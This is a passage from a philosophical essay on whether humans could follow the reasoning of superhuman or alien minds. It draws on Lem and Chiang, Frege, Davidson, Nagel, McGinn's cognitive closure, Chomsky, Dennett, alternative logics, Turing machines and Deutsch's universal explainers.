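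In the afterword to "Golem XIV", Lem makes another argument that would apply even with a patient teacher. The narrator says that alchemists given quantum mechanics could not have built a reactor or a bomb with it. They would have noticed only that it clashed with what they already believed. That seems right, but the obstacle it describes is a lack of preparation. Isaac Newton spent years on alchemy and died in 1727, and physicists with the same kind of brain worked out quantum mechanics about two centuries later. The alchemists' difficulty would be permanent only if no sequence of lessons could lead from their ideas to ours.

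Chiang suggests a different reason why people might never catch up. The papers his scientists have deciphered are ten years old. If metahuman science keeps speeding up, the backlog will grow every year, even if people could eventually understand any single paper.

### What a story is evidence for

A story can show that a situation makes sense by describing it in detail. Chiang's interpreters, for example, show that scientists could have a use for a discovery they don't understand. Stories are good at this because the writer has to describe what people do all day.

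Readers are poor at spotting inconsistencies. In Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV*, Creve's foreword says that Golem can articulate thoughts up to 400,000 times faster than a person, while the visitors' instructions say that it thinks more than a million times faster. The figures may measure different things, or Lem may have made a mistake. Most readers won't notice, and the book is just as convincing with the discrepancy. The reasoning that an author leaves out could contain a larger contradiction, since nobody can inspect it.

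Whether such minds could exist is a question for biology, physics and computer science. *Reason Liberated*, a scholarly article on "Golem XIV", treats the book as an illustration of how an ordinary computer might develop into a conscious superintelligence. The illustration is good but omits the crucial step. One of the book's fictional prefaces compares a thinking machine to a lump of uranium, in which a reaction dies out below a critical mass. Above a similar threshold, the machine improves itself, but the preface's writer says he cannot go into the details. "Understand" has a similar gap. Bowdoin College's *Dissecting the Neuroscience Behind Ted Chiang’s Understand* objects to Chiang's premise that a drug could produce great intelligence by adding synapses, the connections between brain cells. If that objection is correct, the story is still coherent, but we can learn nothing from it about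 what a real drug could do.

Stories are even less informative about how likely these minds are, or how far beyond us they would be, because authors choose the size of the gap, often by making a comparison. On the Extropians email list, Hal Finney (1998) examined the popular comparison that posthumans will be to us as we are to insects, which understand nothing about human society. But insects, unlike people, have no language in which anyone could explain it to them. Lem's scientists try comparing themselves to children talking with an adult, which suggests a very different future, because children grow up. Which comparison fits depends on what human minds can learn, and neither Lem nor Chiang could settle that by writing a story.

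## Could another mind reason by a different logic?

The superhuman minds in Lem's and Chiang's stories know more than people do, but when they explain themselves they argue in familiar ways. A stranger mind might start from premises we accept and draw conclusions that, by our rules, do not follow from them. If its rules were just as good as ours, more time and paper might not help us follow it.

Conant (1991), in *The Search for Logically Alien Thought*, quotes Descartes as holding that God could have made contradictions true, and that only the minds God gave us prevent us from conceiving of this. Descartes thought we could still know it was possible, just as we can touch a mountain but can't put our arms around it. Immanuel Kant took the opposite view, that the laws of logic are the rules of all thinking, whoever does it.

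### Frege's beings

Gottlob Frege, the German mathematician who founded modern logic, discussed minds that reason by a different logic in the foreword to his *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (1893). He wanted to derive arithmetic from a few basic laws of logic by proofs without gaps, as the translators' introduction to the 2013 translation explains. In the foreword, he criticized Benno Erdmann, one of several logicians who treated the laws of logic as descriptions of how human beings think. If they were right, there might be beings whose laws of thought contradict ours.

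One law of logic is that every object is identical with itself. Frege's opponent has to read it as a report that people in 1893 cannot believe otherwise. If other beings could believe otherwise, the opponent would say that they have their law and we have ours. Frege said he would call such thinking "a hitherto unknown type of madness".

His argument for this verdict starts by asking who is right, these beings or us. An opponent who accepts the question admits that truth is more than what somebody is disposed to believe, while one who rejects it cannot claim that his own theory is true, only that people like him cannot help believing it. Conant develops this into a dilemma. If the beings' judgments contradict ours, we are already applying our own notion of contradiction to them. If they merely differ, as two cows' moos do, we have no reason to think the beings are reasoning.

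Frege was surely right that an inference does not become valid because some creature is built to make it. The dilemma is less conclusive, because there could be beings whom we understand well enough to see that they are wrong. Frege's interpreters disagree about whether he allowed for such beings. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker think he did, and that the beings are thinkers, though very bad ones. Conant reads him as saying that nothing counts as thinking unless it accords with logic. A strict version of that view is hard to believe, because it implies that people who make logical mistakes are not thinking. A milder version, which requires only that thinkers can recognize their mistakes, is more plausible. Similarly, a chess player who carelessly moves a knight like a bishop is still playing chess if they take the move back when somebody points it out, but someone who moves the pieces any way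 they like and sees nothing to correct is not.

Ludwig Wittgenstein later imagined people who sell timber by the area a pile covers, whatever its height. If we spread the same logs over more ground, they say that there is now more wood and that it costs more. The philosopher Barry Stroud pointed out in 1965 that these people are easy to picture at first but get harder to picture as we fill in the story. If they don't expect to build a bigger house from the logs after spreading them out, "more wood" is probably a bad translation of what they said, and if they do, it is hard to see how they get anything built.

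### Why a rule is not one more premise

Lewis Carroll, who taught mathematics at Oxford, published a short dialogue about inference in 1895. In Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, the argument comes from Euclid:

- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: These two sides are equal to each other.

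In Carroll's dialogue, the Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, because he does not yet accept that if A and B are true, Z must be true. Achilles writes that down as C and asks him to accept it too. The Tortoise does, but asks why he must now accept Z. Achilles replies that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and has to write that down as D. Some months later, Achilles has written a thousand and one steps, and the Tortoise still has not accepted Z. According to Abeles and Moktefi's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (2017), nobody replied to the piece in Carroll's lifetime, though philosophers of logic now consider it a classic.

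The Tortoise agrees to everything Achilles writes down but never infers anything. To infer Z, he would have to move from A and B to Z, and adding another sentence to the notebook cannot do that for him. Conant explains that Frege stated his rules of inference in ordinary prose, outside his logical symbolism, for a similar reason, since every proof in the symbolism already relied on them. Similarly, the proof checker Lean can store "if A and B, then Z" as a theorem, but it derives Z only because its programmers built in a way of applying such theorems.

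So to learn aliens' logic, we would have to see which steps they take when they reason, as well as which truths they accept. People could then practise those steps, but being able to follow them would not make them good reasoning.

Suppose a linguist meets aliens who regularly infer "P" from "P zik Q" and "Q". She has translated "P zik Q" as "if P, then Q". On that translation, the aliens would conclude that the dog is out from "if the dog is out, the gate is open" and "the gate is open". Anyone can learn this rule in a minute, but it gives a false conclusion whenever the gate is open and the dog is indoors.

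But she may have translated "zik" backwards. If "P zik Q" means "P, if Q", the aliens are making an inference we all make every day. She can check by seeing which of two dogs they say "the dog is out zik the gate is open" about. The first dog bolts whenever the gate is open, but can also jump the fence. The second can leave only by the gate, and seldom goes out even when it's open. If the aliens say the sentence about the first dog and deny it about the second, she mistranslated the word and they are reasoning correctly.

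### Davidson's interpreter

The American philosopher Donald Davidson thought that anyone who interprets another mind is in the linguist's position. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, attacks the idea that people might organise experience so differently that nothing in one person's scheme corresponds to anything in another's. He begins by tying schemes to languages, so that if two schemes differ this much, nobody can translate one language into the other. To believe in a totally alien scheme, we would therefore need a reason other than translation to think the aliens' noises are a language.

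Davidson considers two definitions of a language. The first is anything that organises the world. He argues that to organise a closet is to arrange the things in it, so if we can say which things the aliens are arranging, we have begun to translate. The second is anything that fits the evidence. A theory that fits all possible evidence is, he says, simply true, so an alien scheme would have to be largely true and also untranslatable.

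Davidson thinks we cannot make sense of that combination. He relies on the logician Alfred Tarski, who held that a theory of truth for a language must yield, for every sentence, a statement like this: "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. Here "snow is white" translates the German sentence. Davidson concludes that we do not understand truth, as applied to a language, independently of translation.

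Davidson then considers a language that we can translate only in part. At the start, the interpreter knows only which sentences the speakers accept. Which ones they accept depends on what they mean and what they believe, and she knows neither. In Davidson's example, a friend watches a ketch sail by and says, "Look at that handsome yawl." The two boats differ in where the smaller mast stands. The friend may have misjudged the boat, or he may use the word "yawl" differently. If he has good eyesight and a clear view, it is more likely that he uses the word differently.

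With strangers, the interpreter can make such judgments only by assuming that they are right about most things by her own standards, and choosing translations that fit this assumption. Davidson calls this charity, and says that it is "not an option, but a condition of having a workable theory". In "Radical Interpretation" (1973), he also has the interpreter start by fitting her own logic onto the foreign language. Until she has found words for "not", "and" and "if", she cannot tell which sentences the speakers treat as reasons for others. When the aliens seem to break her rules, she will usually do better to suspect that she has mistranslated one of these words.

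Davidson concludes that we could never have good grounds for saying that somebody else's concepts or beliefs differ radically from our own. This limits what we could find out but leaves open whether such minds exist. He says it would be equally wrong to announce that all speakers share one conceptual scheme.

Davidson considers an objection in which we can translate Saturnian into English, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. He asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating anything, but we might have good evidence. If they regularly passed on Plutonian warnings of solar storms, and the storms arrived on time, we could reasonably believe that Plutonian was a language, even if most of it was never translated for us.

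### Nagel's permanent children

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), the philosopher Thomas Nagel argues that the world may contain things that human beings could never conceive. He asks us to imagine people whose mental age stays at nine. We can translate their language into part of ours, but they can never understand general relativity or Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof. If the rest of us had never existed, general relativity would still be true, and they would still be unable to conceive of it. Nagel says that higher beings might stand to us as we stand to these people, and that even if no such beings exist, there may be truths that only they could have understood.

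Nagel calls Davidson an idealist because he thinks Davidson's view implies that whatever exists must be something we could conceive. Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, finds Nagel's argument against this idealism unconvincing and offers a different one, but also argues that Davidson does not hold the view. *Thomas Nagel’s view that Davidson is an idealist* explains how Davidson could avoid idealism. A child may know every word in a sentence and still be unable to grasp the truth it expresses, and the same may be true of adults and some English sentences. Davidson could then allow for truths that nobody can conceive, as long as our language can express them.

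That is a fair defence of Davidson. Nagel's example is still good evidence that what is true does not depend on what a given group can understand, but it does not support the idea of an alien logic. The permanent nine-year-olds reason as we do, but not as far. If one of them knows that the shop is shut on Sundays and that today is Sunday, he can work out that the shop is shut, and a proof of Gödel's theorem contains many steps of this kind. He lacks the concepts, and perhaps the memory and patience, to put those steps together.

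### Conant and his critics

Conant thinks that Frege's argument has a stranger consequence than Frege intended. If we conclude from it that illogical thought is impossible, that conclusion can be true only if we understand what it rules out. But the argument was that nobody can make sense of illogical thought, so the conclusion rules out nothing and is as empty as the claim that illogical thought is possible.

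Some readers of Wittgenstein's *Tractatus* reply that the sentence conveys a truth that nobody can put into words. Conant objects that this takes us back to Descartes and his mountain, and that these readers then put the truth into words anyway. He instead draws the lesson from Wittgenstein that, although we imagine illogical thoughts lying beyond a limit to our thinking, nobody has yet given the words "illogical thought" a clear meaning.

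La Vie des idées (2021) describes a volume of 1,069 pages that reprints Conant's essay with eight commentaries, and Spinelli, in *Sofia Miguens (Ed.): The Logical Alien*, suggests reading the book as a commentary "on steroids". One of the contributors, Sullivan (2020), in *Varieties of Alien Thought*, critically examines Conant's reading of Frege on the necessity of logic. The reading matters because if Frege meant only that the beings are mistaken, "they are wrong" makes sense and Conant's puzzle does not arise.

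Conant's argument works best against someone who talks about illogical thought in general without giving an example. It is less persuasive against someone who rejects a particular law of logic and explains why, as several logicians have done.

### Logics that people have learned

In 1908 the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer began to argue against the law of excluded middle, according to which either a statement or its negation is true. He held that a mathematical statement is true only if we can prove it. His student Arend Heyting published rules for the resulting *intuitionistic* logic in 1930. They leave out double negation elimination, the rule that allows us to infer A from "not not A". An intuitionist proves "not A" by showing that any proof of A would lead to a contradiction. Proving "not not A" therefore shows only that A can't be refuted, which isn't enough to prove A.

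Here is an argument that intuitionists reject. We want to show that there are irrational numbers a and b for which a^b is rational. Consider √2^√2, which is either rational or irrational. If it is rational, let a and b both be √2. If it is irrational, let a be √2^√2 and let b be √2. Then

a^b = √2^(√2 × √2) = √2² = 2.

Either way, we have a suitable pair. An intuitionist will ask which pair it is, and the proof gives no answer. She would be happy with a = √2 and b = log₂9, because √2^(log₂9) = √9 = 3. (If log₂9 were a fraction, some power of 2 would equal a power of 9, but the first is even and the second is odd.)

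A reader who had never heard of intuitionistic logic can now see what its supporters reject, why they reject it, and what would satisfy them. Classical and intuitionistic logicians can also translate much of each other's work. In 1929 Valery Glivenko proved that if classical logic can establish a statement built from simpler ones with "and", "or", "not" and "if", then intuitionistic logic can establish the same statement with "not not" in front. For example, intuitionists can prove "not not (A or not A)" without using the rule they reject. Suppose that "A or not A" leads to a contradiction. Then A does too, since A implies "A or not A", so we have "not A". But "not A" also implies "A or not A", which gives us a contradiction, so the supposition is false.

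W. V. Quine argued in 1970 that people who deny a law of classical logic are only changing the subject, because they give words such as "not" a new meaning. Whether intuitionists have different concepts, as his argument implies, or a rival logic, their reasoning is not hard to follow, and students learn it from textbooks.

The philosopher Graham Priest goes further and holds that some contradictions are true. For example, he holds that the sentence "This sentence is false" is both true and false. In classical logic, a contradiction proves everything. Given both A and "not A", we can infer "A or B" from A, and then use "not A" to rule out A and infer B, whatever B may be. Priest's logic, published in 1979, blocks the last step. It allows a statement to be true, false or both, and counts an argument as valid if it never goes from premises that are true, even if also false, to a conclusion that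 is only false. Suppose A is both true and false, and B is only false. Then "A or B" and "not A" are both true and false, so inferring B from them is invalid.

Even Priest does not accept every contradiction. Conant reports that Hilary Putnam once defended the very weak principle that not every statement is both true and false, as a truth it could never be rational to give up. A being that rejected this principle would agree with anything we said and also with its opposite. It would have no more reason to expect rain than sunshine. Frege's word "madness" seems about right for such a being, and it would have no reasoning for us to follow.

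People invented all these logics, so it is no surprise that people can learn them. An alien logic might be much harder to learn. But the aliens would have to take recognisable steps, and we could practise those steps and check whether they ever led from truths to falsehoods. A rule that never did would be a valid rule we had not thought of. Nobody has described a valid rule that people could not understand once it was explained.

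### Endless proofs and unknown words

People can understand some rules that they could never use. The omega rule in logic lets us conclude that every whole number has a property once we have proved separately that 0 has it, that 1 has it, and so on without end. We can easily see that this is valid, but nobody could finish infinitely many proofs. A mind that could would be able to settle any question in arithmetic. We would agree with every step of its proofs, but they would be too long for us to follow to the end.

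Unfamiliar concepts cause a different problem. We can see that "Every glim is a trop; this is a glim; so this is a trop" is valid without knowing what a glim is. An alien argument could consist entirely of such steps, and we could check them all and still have no idea what the argument was about. A proof of Gödel's theorem would look roughly like this to Nagel's permanent children. Usually somebody can explain a new word to us, but Davidson's argument leaves open the possibility that we might translate most of what the aliens said and never understand the rest.

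## Are some ideas closed to the human mind in principle?

A monkey cannot follow even a short, valid argument about electrons, because it cannot acquire the concept of an electron. In his 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?*, the philosopher Colin McGinn named this condition *cognitive closure*. He defines a type of mind M as cognitively closed to a property P, or a theory T, if and only if M's procedures for forming concepts "cannot extend to a grasp of P (or an understanding of T)".

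The claim that some ideas are closed to the human mind in principle is a strong one, as Vlerick and Boudry (2017) spell out in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*. The obstacle has to lie in the mind. Our inability to observe anything beyond the edge of the visible universe doesn't count, because even the cleverest alien standing here would have the same limit. The obstacle also has to exist in principle, which rules out questions that people never find the time or money to answer. And it has to be complete, so that a true theory of the matter is out of reach.

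McGinn adds that closure is usually relative to a kind of mind. Arithmetic, for example, is closed to armadillos but not to us. A problem is absolutely closed only if no possible mind could solve it. If other minds can think things that people never could, those things are closed relative to us. The usual argument that such things exist begins with animals.

### From rats to people

McGinn says that evolution produced minds as it produced bodies, and that each kind of mind suits some tasks better than others. A monkey may be able to grasp ideas that a rat cannot, and we may be able to grasp ideas that a monkey cannot. He sees no reason to expect that humans can grasp everything.

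He took this view partly from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who in the 1970s distinguished *problems*, which human minds are equipped to solve, from *mysteries*, which they are not. In *Noam Chomsky and Andrea Moro on the Limits of Our Comprehension*, Chomsky says that a rat can learn quite complicated mazes but never one that requires it to turn right at every prime number, because it has no concept of a prime and nobody can give it one. He asks why people should be any different, unless we are "some kind of angels".

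Chomsky cites no experiment, but one could test whether a rat had learned the prime-number rule or only memorised the turns. After learning to turn right at junctions 2, 3, 5 and 7, the rat would have to turn right at 11 and 13, which it had never seen, and not at 12. Few people would expect it to succeed.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor reached a similar conclusion without relying on evolution. He called a mind *epistemically bounded* if there are significant constraints on the beliefs it can entertain, and he thought every finite mind is bounded because its structure limits what it can represent. *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) quotes his view that there must be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think". A mind might lack the necessary concepts, but *Epistemic boundedness* (1993) also describes other sources of boundedness, including limits on the hypotheses a mind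 can come up with. A teacher could help with limits on hypotheses, since people can often follow an idea they would never have had themselves.

The argument from biology goes like this:

1. Every other species we know of has a mind that cannot acquire certain concepts.
2. The human mind is also a product of evolution.
3. So there are probably concepts that the human mind cannot acquire.
4. What exists does not depend on what people can conceive, so some true theories may require those concepts.

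Other animals give us some reason to expect that human thought has limits. But they are poor guides to where those limits are, because they lack human language, writing and mathematics, which people use to acquire most of their difficult concepts. Tools can also overcome biological limits. People cannot breathe on the Moon, but astronauts walked there by taking air with them. In 1900, someone could have wrongly ruled this out because no animal had ever left the atmosphere and the human body had evolved like any other. Chomsky (2014) makes a similar allowance in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, noting that people cannot navigate as ants and bees do but can sometimes match them with instruments.

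Another of Chomsky's arguments does not depend on comparing species. The genes that enable us to grow arms and legs also prevent us from growing wings. In *What Can We Understand?*, Chomsky (2014) applies this to thought, using the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's idea that the mind supplies a narrow range of "admissible hypotheses". Without such a restriction, people would have no hope of finding correct theories, but the same restriction must exclude other hypotheses. It may even exclude some questions that a different mind would recognize as the right ones to ask.

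This is a good argument that the human mind has a definite structure, but it does not show that some true theories are out of reach. Morse code uses only dots, dashes and pauses, yet an operator can send the text of any book with it. The structure of human thought might exclude some ideas, or it might only affect how people have to express them.

McGinn no longer accepts that abilities entail limits. In *Cognitive Closure Generalized*, he asks why being good at knowing some things should make anyone bad at knowing others, and notes that some animals have eyes in the back of their heads. He prefers an economic explanation of cognitive limits, in which brains use a lot of resources and natural selection favors only abilities that help an animal survive. But people understand general relativity, which never helped anybody survive on the savannah. McGinn allows for this in a footnote, where he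 says that useful faculties have by-products and that we have to consider the remaining cases one at a time. If so, we cannot work out from biology alone which theories are closed to us.

### What language adds

In *The Brain and its Boundaries*, a review of McGinn's book on consciousness, Dennett (1991) uses Chomsky's own linguistics against this pessimism. Chomsky and Fodor both emphasised that people can understand an unlimited number of sentences. For example, you have probably never read "The armadillo returned the violin on Thursday", but you understood it at once. Dennett asks why, if people can understand all the sentences of their language, they can't understand the ones that best express the solution to the problem of consciousness.

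Dennett is also unconvinced by the monkey example. A monkey cannot understand the answers to questions about electrons, but it cannot understand the questions either, so it "isn't baffled, not even a little bit", whereas people understand the questions about consciousness quite well. He challenges McGinn to produce a real creature that definitely understands some question but definitely cannot understand the answer.

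McGinn had already imagined a creature that could ask a question but never understand the answer. The philosopher David Hume held that all ideas are copies of things we have perceived. A creature whose mind worked like this could never form the idea of an atom. It could still notice that ice melts, but it would wonder why forever. This shows that a conceivable mind could be permanently puzzled, though not that any real mind is. But Dennett's demand for a real example may be unfair, because people are the only creatures we know of that ask such questions.

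Chomsky answered another optimist, the physicist David Deutsch, by pointing out that something infinite can still leave things out, and the same reply applies to Dennett. English has infinitely many sentences, for example, but none of them is a sentence of Greek. The example is awkward, because people can translate Greek into English. Chomsky needs a thought that has no translation, and counting sentences can't show whether one exists.

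Dennett's argument has a gap as well. The sentence that solves the problem may contain a word we do not have. We can define many new words, such as "involution", using old ones. But if we could neither build the word's concept from the ones we have nor learn it from experience, the sentence would be no use to us.

The physicist David Wolpert (2022) is much less impressed by language than Dennett. He calls it perhaps the most important aid to thought that humanity has developed, but emphasises how "horribly limited" it is. Since people ultimately formulate mathematics in human language, he asks whether mathematics is deeply limited too.

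One known limit is that in any one language, most real numbers have no description of their own. We can arrange all of a language's finite descriptions in an endless list, with the shortest first, but Georg Cantor proved in 1874 that no list, even an endless one, can contain every real number. Mathematicians discovered this limit using finite strings of symbols, and they can still prove theorems about all the real numbers at once. The limit would also apply to aliens who wrote in finite strings, so it gives us no reason to think they could express more than we can.

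### Having a theory and grasping it

McGinn's main example of closure is how consciousness depends on the brain. He assumes that some natural property of the brain, P, explains this dependence. You can know by introspection that you are in pain, but not how the pain depends on your brain. You can look at a brain and see its shape, its colour and what goes on in its parts, all laid out in space, but McGinn thinks no property of this kind could explain pain.

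Scientists can also infer things they cannot see, but he argues that inference will not lead them to P. When people formed the concept of a molecule, they thought of ordinary objects and imagined much smaller ones. And to explain what we observe in a brain, he says, we need only physical properties, not consciousness. He concludes that P is permanently closed to us, even though the theory that describes it is no more miraculous than our theory of how the liver produces bile.

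McGinn considers introspection and the study of the brain separately, but researchers use them together. They record a volunteer's brain activity while she reports what she sees, and a theory that explained both the recordings and the reports would have to include consciousness. McGinn could answer that this method yields only a list of which brain states go with which experiences. That may be true so far, but such lists have led to explanations before. Chemists had tables of how the elements combine long before physicists could explain them.

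Vlerick and Boudry object that McGinn confuses two meanings of "understanding". In one sense, people understand part of the world if they have an accurate and coherent theory of it. In the other, they understand a theory if they can grasp it intuitively. People could grasp Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy, although it was false. They might also have a true theory that none of them could grasp, a possibility that Vlerick and Boudry say McGinn overlooks. He describes heads spinning in confusion and concludes that we could never produce the true theory, but the confusion is at most evidence that we could not grasp it.

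A four-dimensional cube, or tesseract, illustrates the difference between understanding something and picturing it. Boudry and his colleagues point out that mathematicians can work out its properties, although it is doubtful that they can visualise it. Even people who can't picture a tesseract can follow how to count its corners and edges. Moving an ordinary cube in a direction at right angles to all its edges produces a tesseract. The cube has 8 corners, so its starting and finishing positions together give the tesseract 16. The cube's 12 edges give 24 in the same way, and each of its 8 corners traces out another edge as it moves, making 32 edges in total.

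Quantum mechanics is a more important example, because it describes the actual world. Suppose that a physicist sends single photons, or particles of light, at a half-silvered mirror, from which two routes lead to a second half-silvered mirror and then to two detectors, A and B. The theory gives each route a number called an amplitude. To find the probability that a photon reaches a detector, we add the amplitudes for the two routes and square the total. In a suitable arrangement, the amplitudes are ½ and ½ for detector A, and ½ and −½ for detector B. So the probabilities are

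A: (½ + ½)² = 1  
B: (½ − ½)² = 0.

Every photon arrives at A. If one route is blocked, the probability for B becomes (½)² = ¼, so a quarter of the photons reach B, which none reached when both routes were open. (In general, amplitudes are complex numbers, and we square their size.) The arithmetic is easy and experiments confirm it, but it is very hard to say what a photon is doing between the mirrors. Physicists have not even agreed on one mathematical object to represent its state. Boudry and his colleagues mention an alternative that uses something like ordinary probabilities, except that some are negative.

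People can have and use a theory without being able to picture what it describes. Vlerick and Boudry need to show a little more than this, because they treat grasping Ptolemy's theory correctly and having a feeling of understanding as the same thing. Physicists may lack that feeling about quantum mechanics, but they understand the theory well enough to derive its consequences and spot one another's mistakes, so it is not an example of a theory that nobody can follow. If science ever produced such a theory, people would have the truth about something without being able to follow the reasoning behind it.

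McGinn also deserves some defence, because his 1989 article considers and rejects the suggestion that we might already have the right explanation and still find it mysterious. He thinks that if God revealed P, the property of the brain that explains consciousness, the mystery would disappear. But he argues that we could never perceive P in the brain because, whatever we saw there, we would still be baffled about how it could produce consciousness. Vlerick and Boudry are right that such bafflement is weak evidence, since many good theories baffled people at first.

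Chomsky's favourite case is gravity. Isaac Newton and the best scientists of his time thought it absurd that one body could act on another across empty space. According to Chomsky, nobody ever removed the absurdity, and physicists lowered their goals from making the world intelligible to finding intelligible theories about it. Boudry and his colleagues write that Chomsky overlooks the possibility that science could progress beyond what humans can comprehend, but he seems to be describing just that. They would call the result a successful theory that people find hard to imagine, even though Chomsky would consider it a permanent mystery.

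### A wall or a swamp?

McGinn supports his biological argument by asking us to imagine someone claiming that everything was knowable to Cro-Magnon man. Boudry and his colleagues use much the same period to argue the opposite. They imagine alien anthropologists who visit Earth 40,000 years ago and report that human brains evolved to deal with slow, medium-sized objects and will never understand curved space-time. The aliens would have been wrong, although the human brain has hardly changed since.

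The help that people had changed. Writing extends memory, mathematics and computers let us model the climate, and detectors turn ultraviolet light into something we can see. People also divide up the work. Boudry and his colleagues say that probably no single scientist understands everything involved in the discovery of the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists detected in 2012. They say the scientific community does, at least in the sense that somebody understands each part.

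Aids to intuition can also build on one another. Newton explained how a planet stays in orbit by imagining a cannonball fired so fast from a mountain top that it never lands. Ernest Rutherford later used the planets to explain the atom. Physics students learn his model, find out where it fails, and move on to better ones, until they can often tell that an answer about a quantum system is wrong before doing the calculation.

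Boudry and his colleagues argue that such aids combine without any evident limit. They expect any limit to human understanding to be more like a swamp than a wall, with each step harder than the last but none impossible. *The end of inquiry?*, a preprint by Boudry and Vlerick (2018), had found no good reason to suspect an outer wall. The later article is more cautious and says that nobody can completely rule one out. That is wise, since Chomsky's point about infinity applies to tools as well as to sentences. An endless supply of tools can still leave some things out of reach, just as better telescopes would never let anyone hear a sound.

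McGinn's later version of closure covers many kinds of limits, including those on attention, memory and the length of sentences people can understand. By "logical closure" he means that people strain to follow an argument with even a fairly small number of premises, and soon become incompetent as it gets more complicated. These limits are plausible, but pencil and paper help with most of them. He also writes that we are closed "de facto not de jure", whereas Vlerick and Boudry understood closure as a matter of principle. The two views can be reconciled if he means that a differently built creature could do better. But by counting every lapse of memory as closure, McGinn makes it easy to show that people are closed to many things and says little about whether any theory is beyond them.

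### Could people discover that an idea is closed to them?

We can refer to things we do not understand, so we may be able to identify an idea that people cannot have. A nine-year-old can talk about "whatever Einstein discovered", and McGinn can talk about "the property that explains consciousness". Chomsky sees no contradiction in investigating our own limits, and thinks experiments might help.

A long history of failure is the most obvious evidence that some ideas are closed to us, but McGinn calls it "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive". Chomsky's example of chemistry is a good reason for caution. In 1927 Bertrand Russell observed that nobody could reduce the laws of chemistry to those of physics. This was true of physics as people then understood it, but quantum theory soon changed physics, and the two sciences fitted together. In *Too hard for our kind of mind*, his review of McGinn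 in the London Review of Books, Fodor said that the pessimist generalises from constant failure, while the optimist remembers that a good idea sometimes transforms a hopeless problem. He also asked how an explanation that only God could understand would differ from no explanation at all. We might be unable to tell a question that is closed to us from one that has no answer, or from one that we have framed badly.

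Better evidence might look like an impossibility proof from geometry. For about two thousand years people tried to find a way to divide any given angle into three equal parts with a compass and an unmarked straightedge. Their failure didn't show that the task was impossible, but Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that it was. He showed that each step with these tools amounts to solving a linear or quadratic equation. Trisecting an angle of 60 degrees requires a solution of 8x³ − 6x − 1 = 0, and no series of such equations will produce one. But if you can make two marks on the straightedge, you can trisect any angle, as Archimedes knew.

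McGinn's argument about consciousness has the same form. He lists the ways in which people form concepts and argues that none of them leads to P. Wantzel could complete his list because the rules of the puzzle fix the tools. Nobody has a complete list for the human mind, and people keep inventing new aids to thinking. Boudry and his colleagues therefore demand that anyone who declares a question a mystery show that no possible combination of aids, including future ones, would bring us closer to an answer. That demand is fair to McGinn, because he says which question is closed, but it would be unfair to someone who thinks only that some ideas are probably closed and doesn't claim to know which.

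A complete list would also require a good theory of human thought. In *The Modularity of Mind*, Fodor (1983) feared that science might only ever understand the specialised parts of the mind, such as those that handle perception, and not thinking in general. If he was right, some ideas could be closed to us and we might never be able to prove it.

A teacher could provide more modest evidence. Suppose another mind had a theory that repeatedly predicted things people could not, and spent generations trying to teach it to us. If people could learn equally long and complicated theories from the same teacher, but did no better than chance on new cases of this one however it was taught, they would be in much the same position as the rat at junction 11. If they improved a little with each new notation or example, they would have reason to keep trying.

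## If a person can carry out any computation, can a person follow any argument?

The strongest argument that no idea is beyond human understanding comes from the theory of computation. Nobody can teach a rat to turn right at prime-numbered junctions in a maze, but a person with a pencil can carry out any calculation a computer can, given enough time and paper. If thinking is a kind of calculation, it may seem that people could think anything another mind could.

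### One machine for every calculation

The English mathematician Alan Turing set out to define exactly what a person does when calculating by fixed rules. *On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) compares the person to a machine that can be in only a finite number of conditions. A paper tape divided into squares runs through the machine, which reads one square at a time. The machine's condition and the symbol in the square determine whether it changes the symbol, moves along the tape or goes into a different condition.

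A machine that starts at the right-hand digit of a binary number needs only two rules to add 1 to it. If the current square contains a 1, the machine writes 0 and moves one square to the left. If the square contains a 0 or is blank, the machine writes 1 and stops. Given 1011, which is eleven, the machine turns the last two 1s into 0s and the 0 before them into a 1, giving 1100, which is twelve.

This machine can only add 1. But Turing realised that he could write any machine's rules as a row of symbols, and he designed a *universal machine* that reads another machine's rules from its own tape and carries them out. *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook* credits the passage announcing it with founding modern computer science. A phone is a universal machine with limited memory, so it can run programs written after it left the factory.

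A person can carry out a computation by looking up each rule and obeying it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* defines an effective method as a finite list of exact instructions that a person could carry out, at least in principle, and that gives the desired result in a finite number of steps "if carried out without error". Calculemus' *CT thesis* adds that the person needs no equipment except paper and pencil, and no insight or ingenuity.

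Checking a formal proof is a calculation of this kind. With unlimited paper, time and care, a person could check any formal proof, including all 17 million lines of the machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They could even find a proof of any provable theorem by going through every possible string of symbols, shortest first, until one turned out to be a proof. But neither task requires insight, so completing it does not show that the person can follow the proof.

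### Deutsch's universal explainers

In his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch makes the much stronger claim that people are universal explainers, who can explain anything that anyone can explain. He was replying to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had speculated that some aspects of reality are beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. In the reply, quoted in the forum post *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai*, Deutsch says that if our brains lack only speed and memory, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If they lack something that no machine could supply, he says, then the world is not explicable, and to believe that is "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural".

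Deutsch (2019) gives a shorter version of the argument in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*. All thinking is computation, and any universal computer can imitate any other, so human brains can think anything an artificial mind can. The only limits are speed and memory, which technology can equalise. In the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch considers an alien whose brain has special hardware for some concept. He replies that a device could compute the signals this hardware sends to the rest of the brain, and that we could connect such a device to a human brain.

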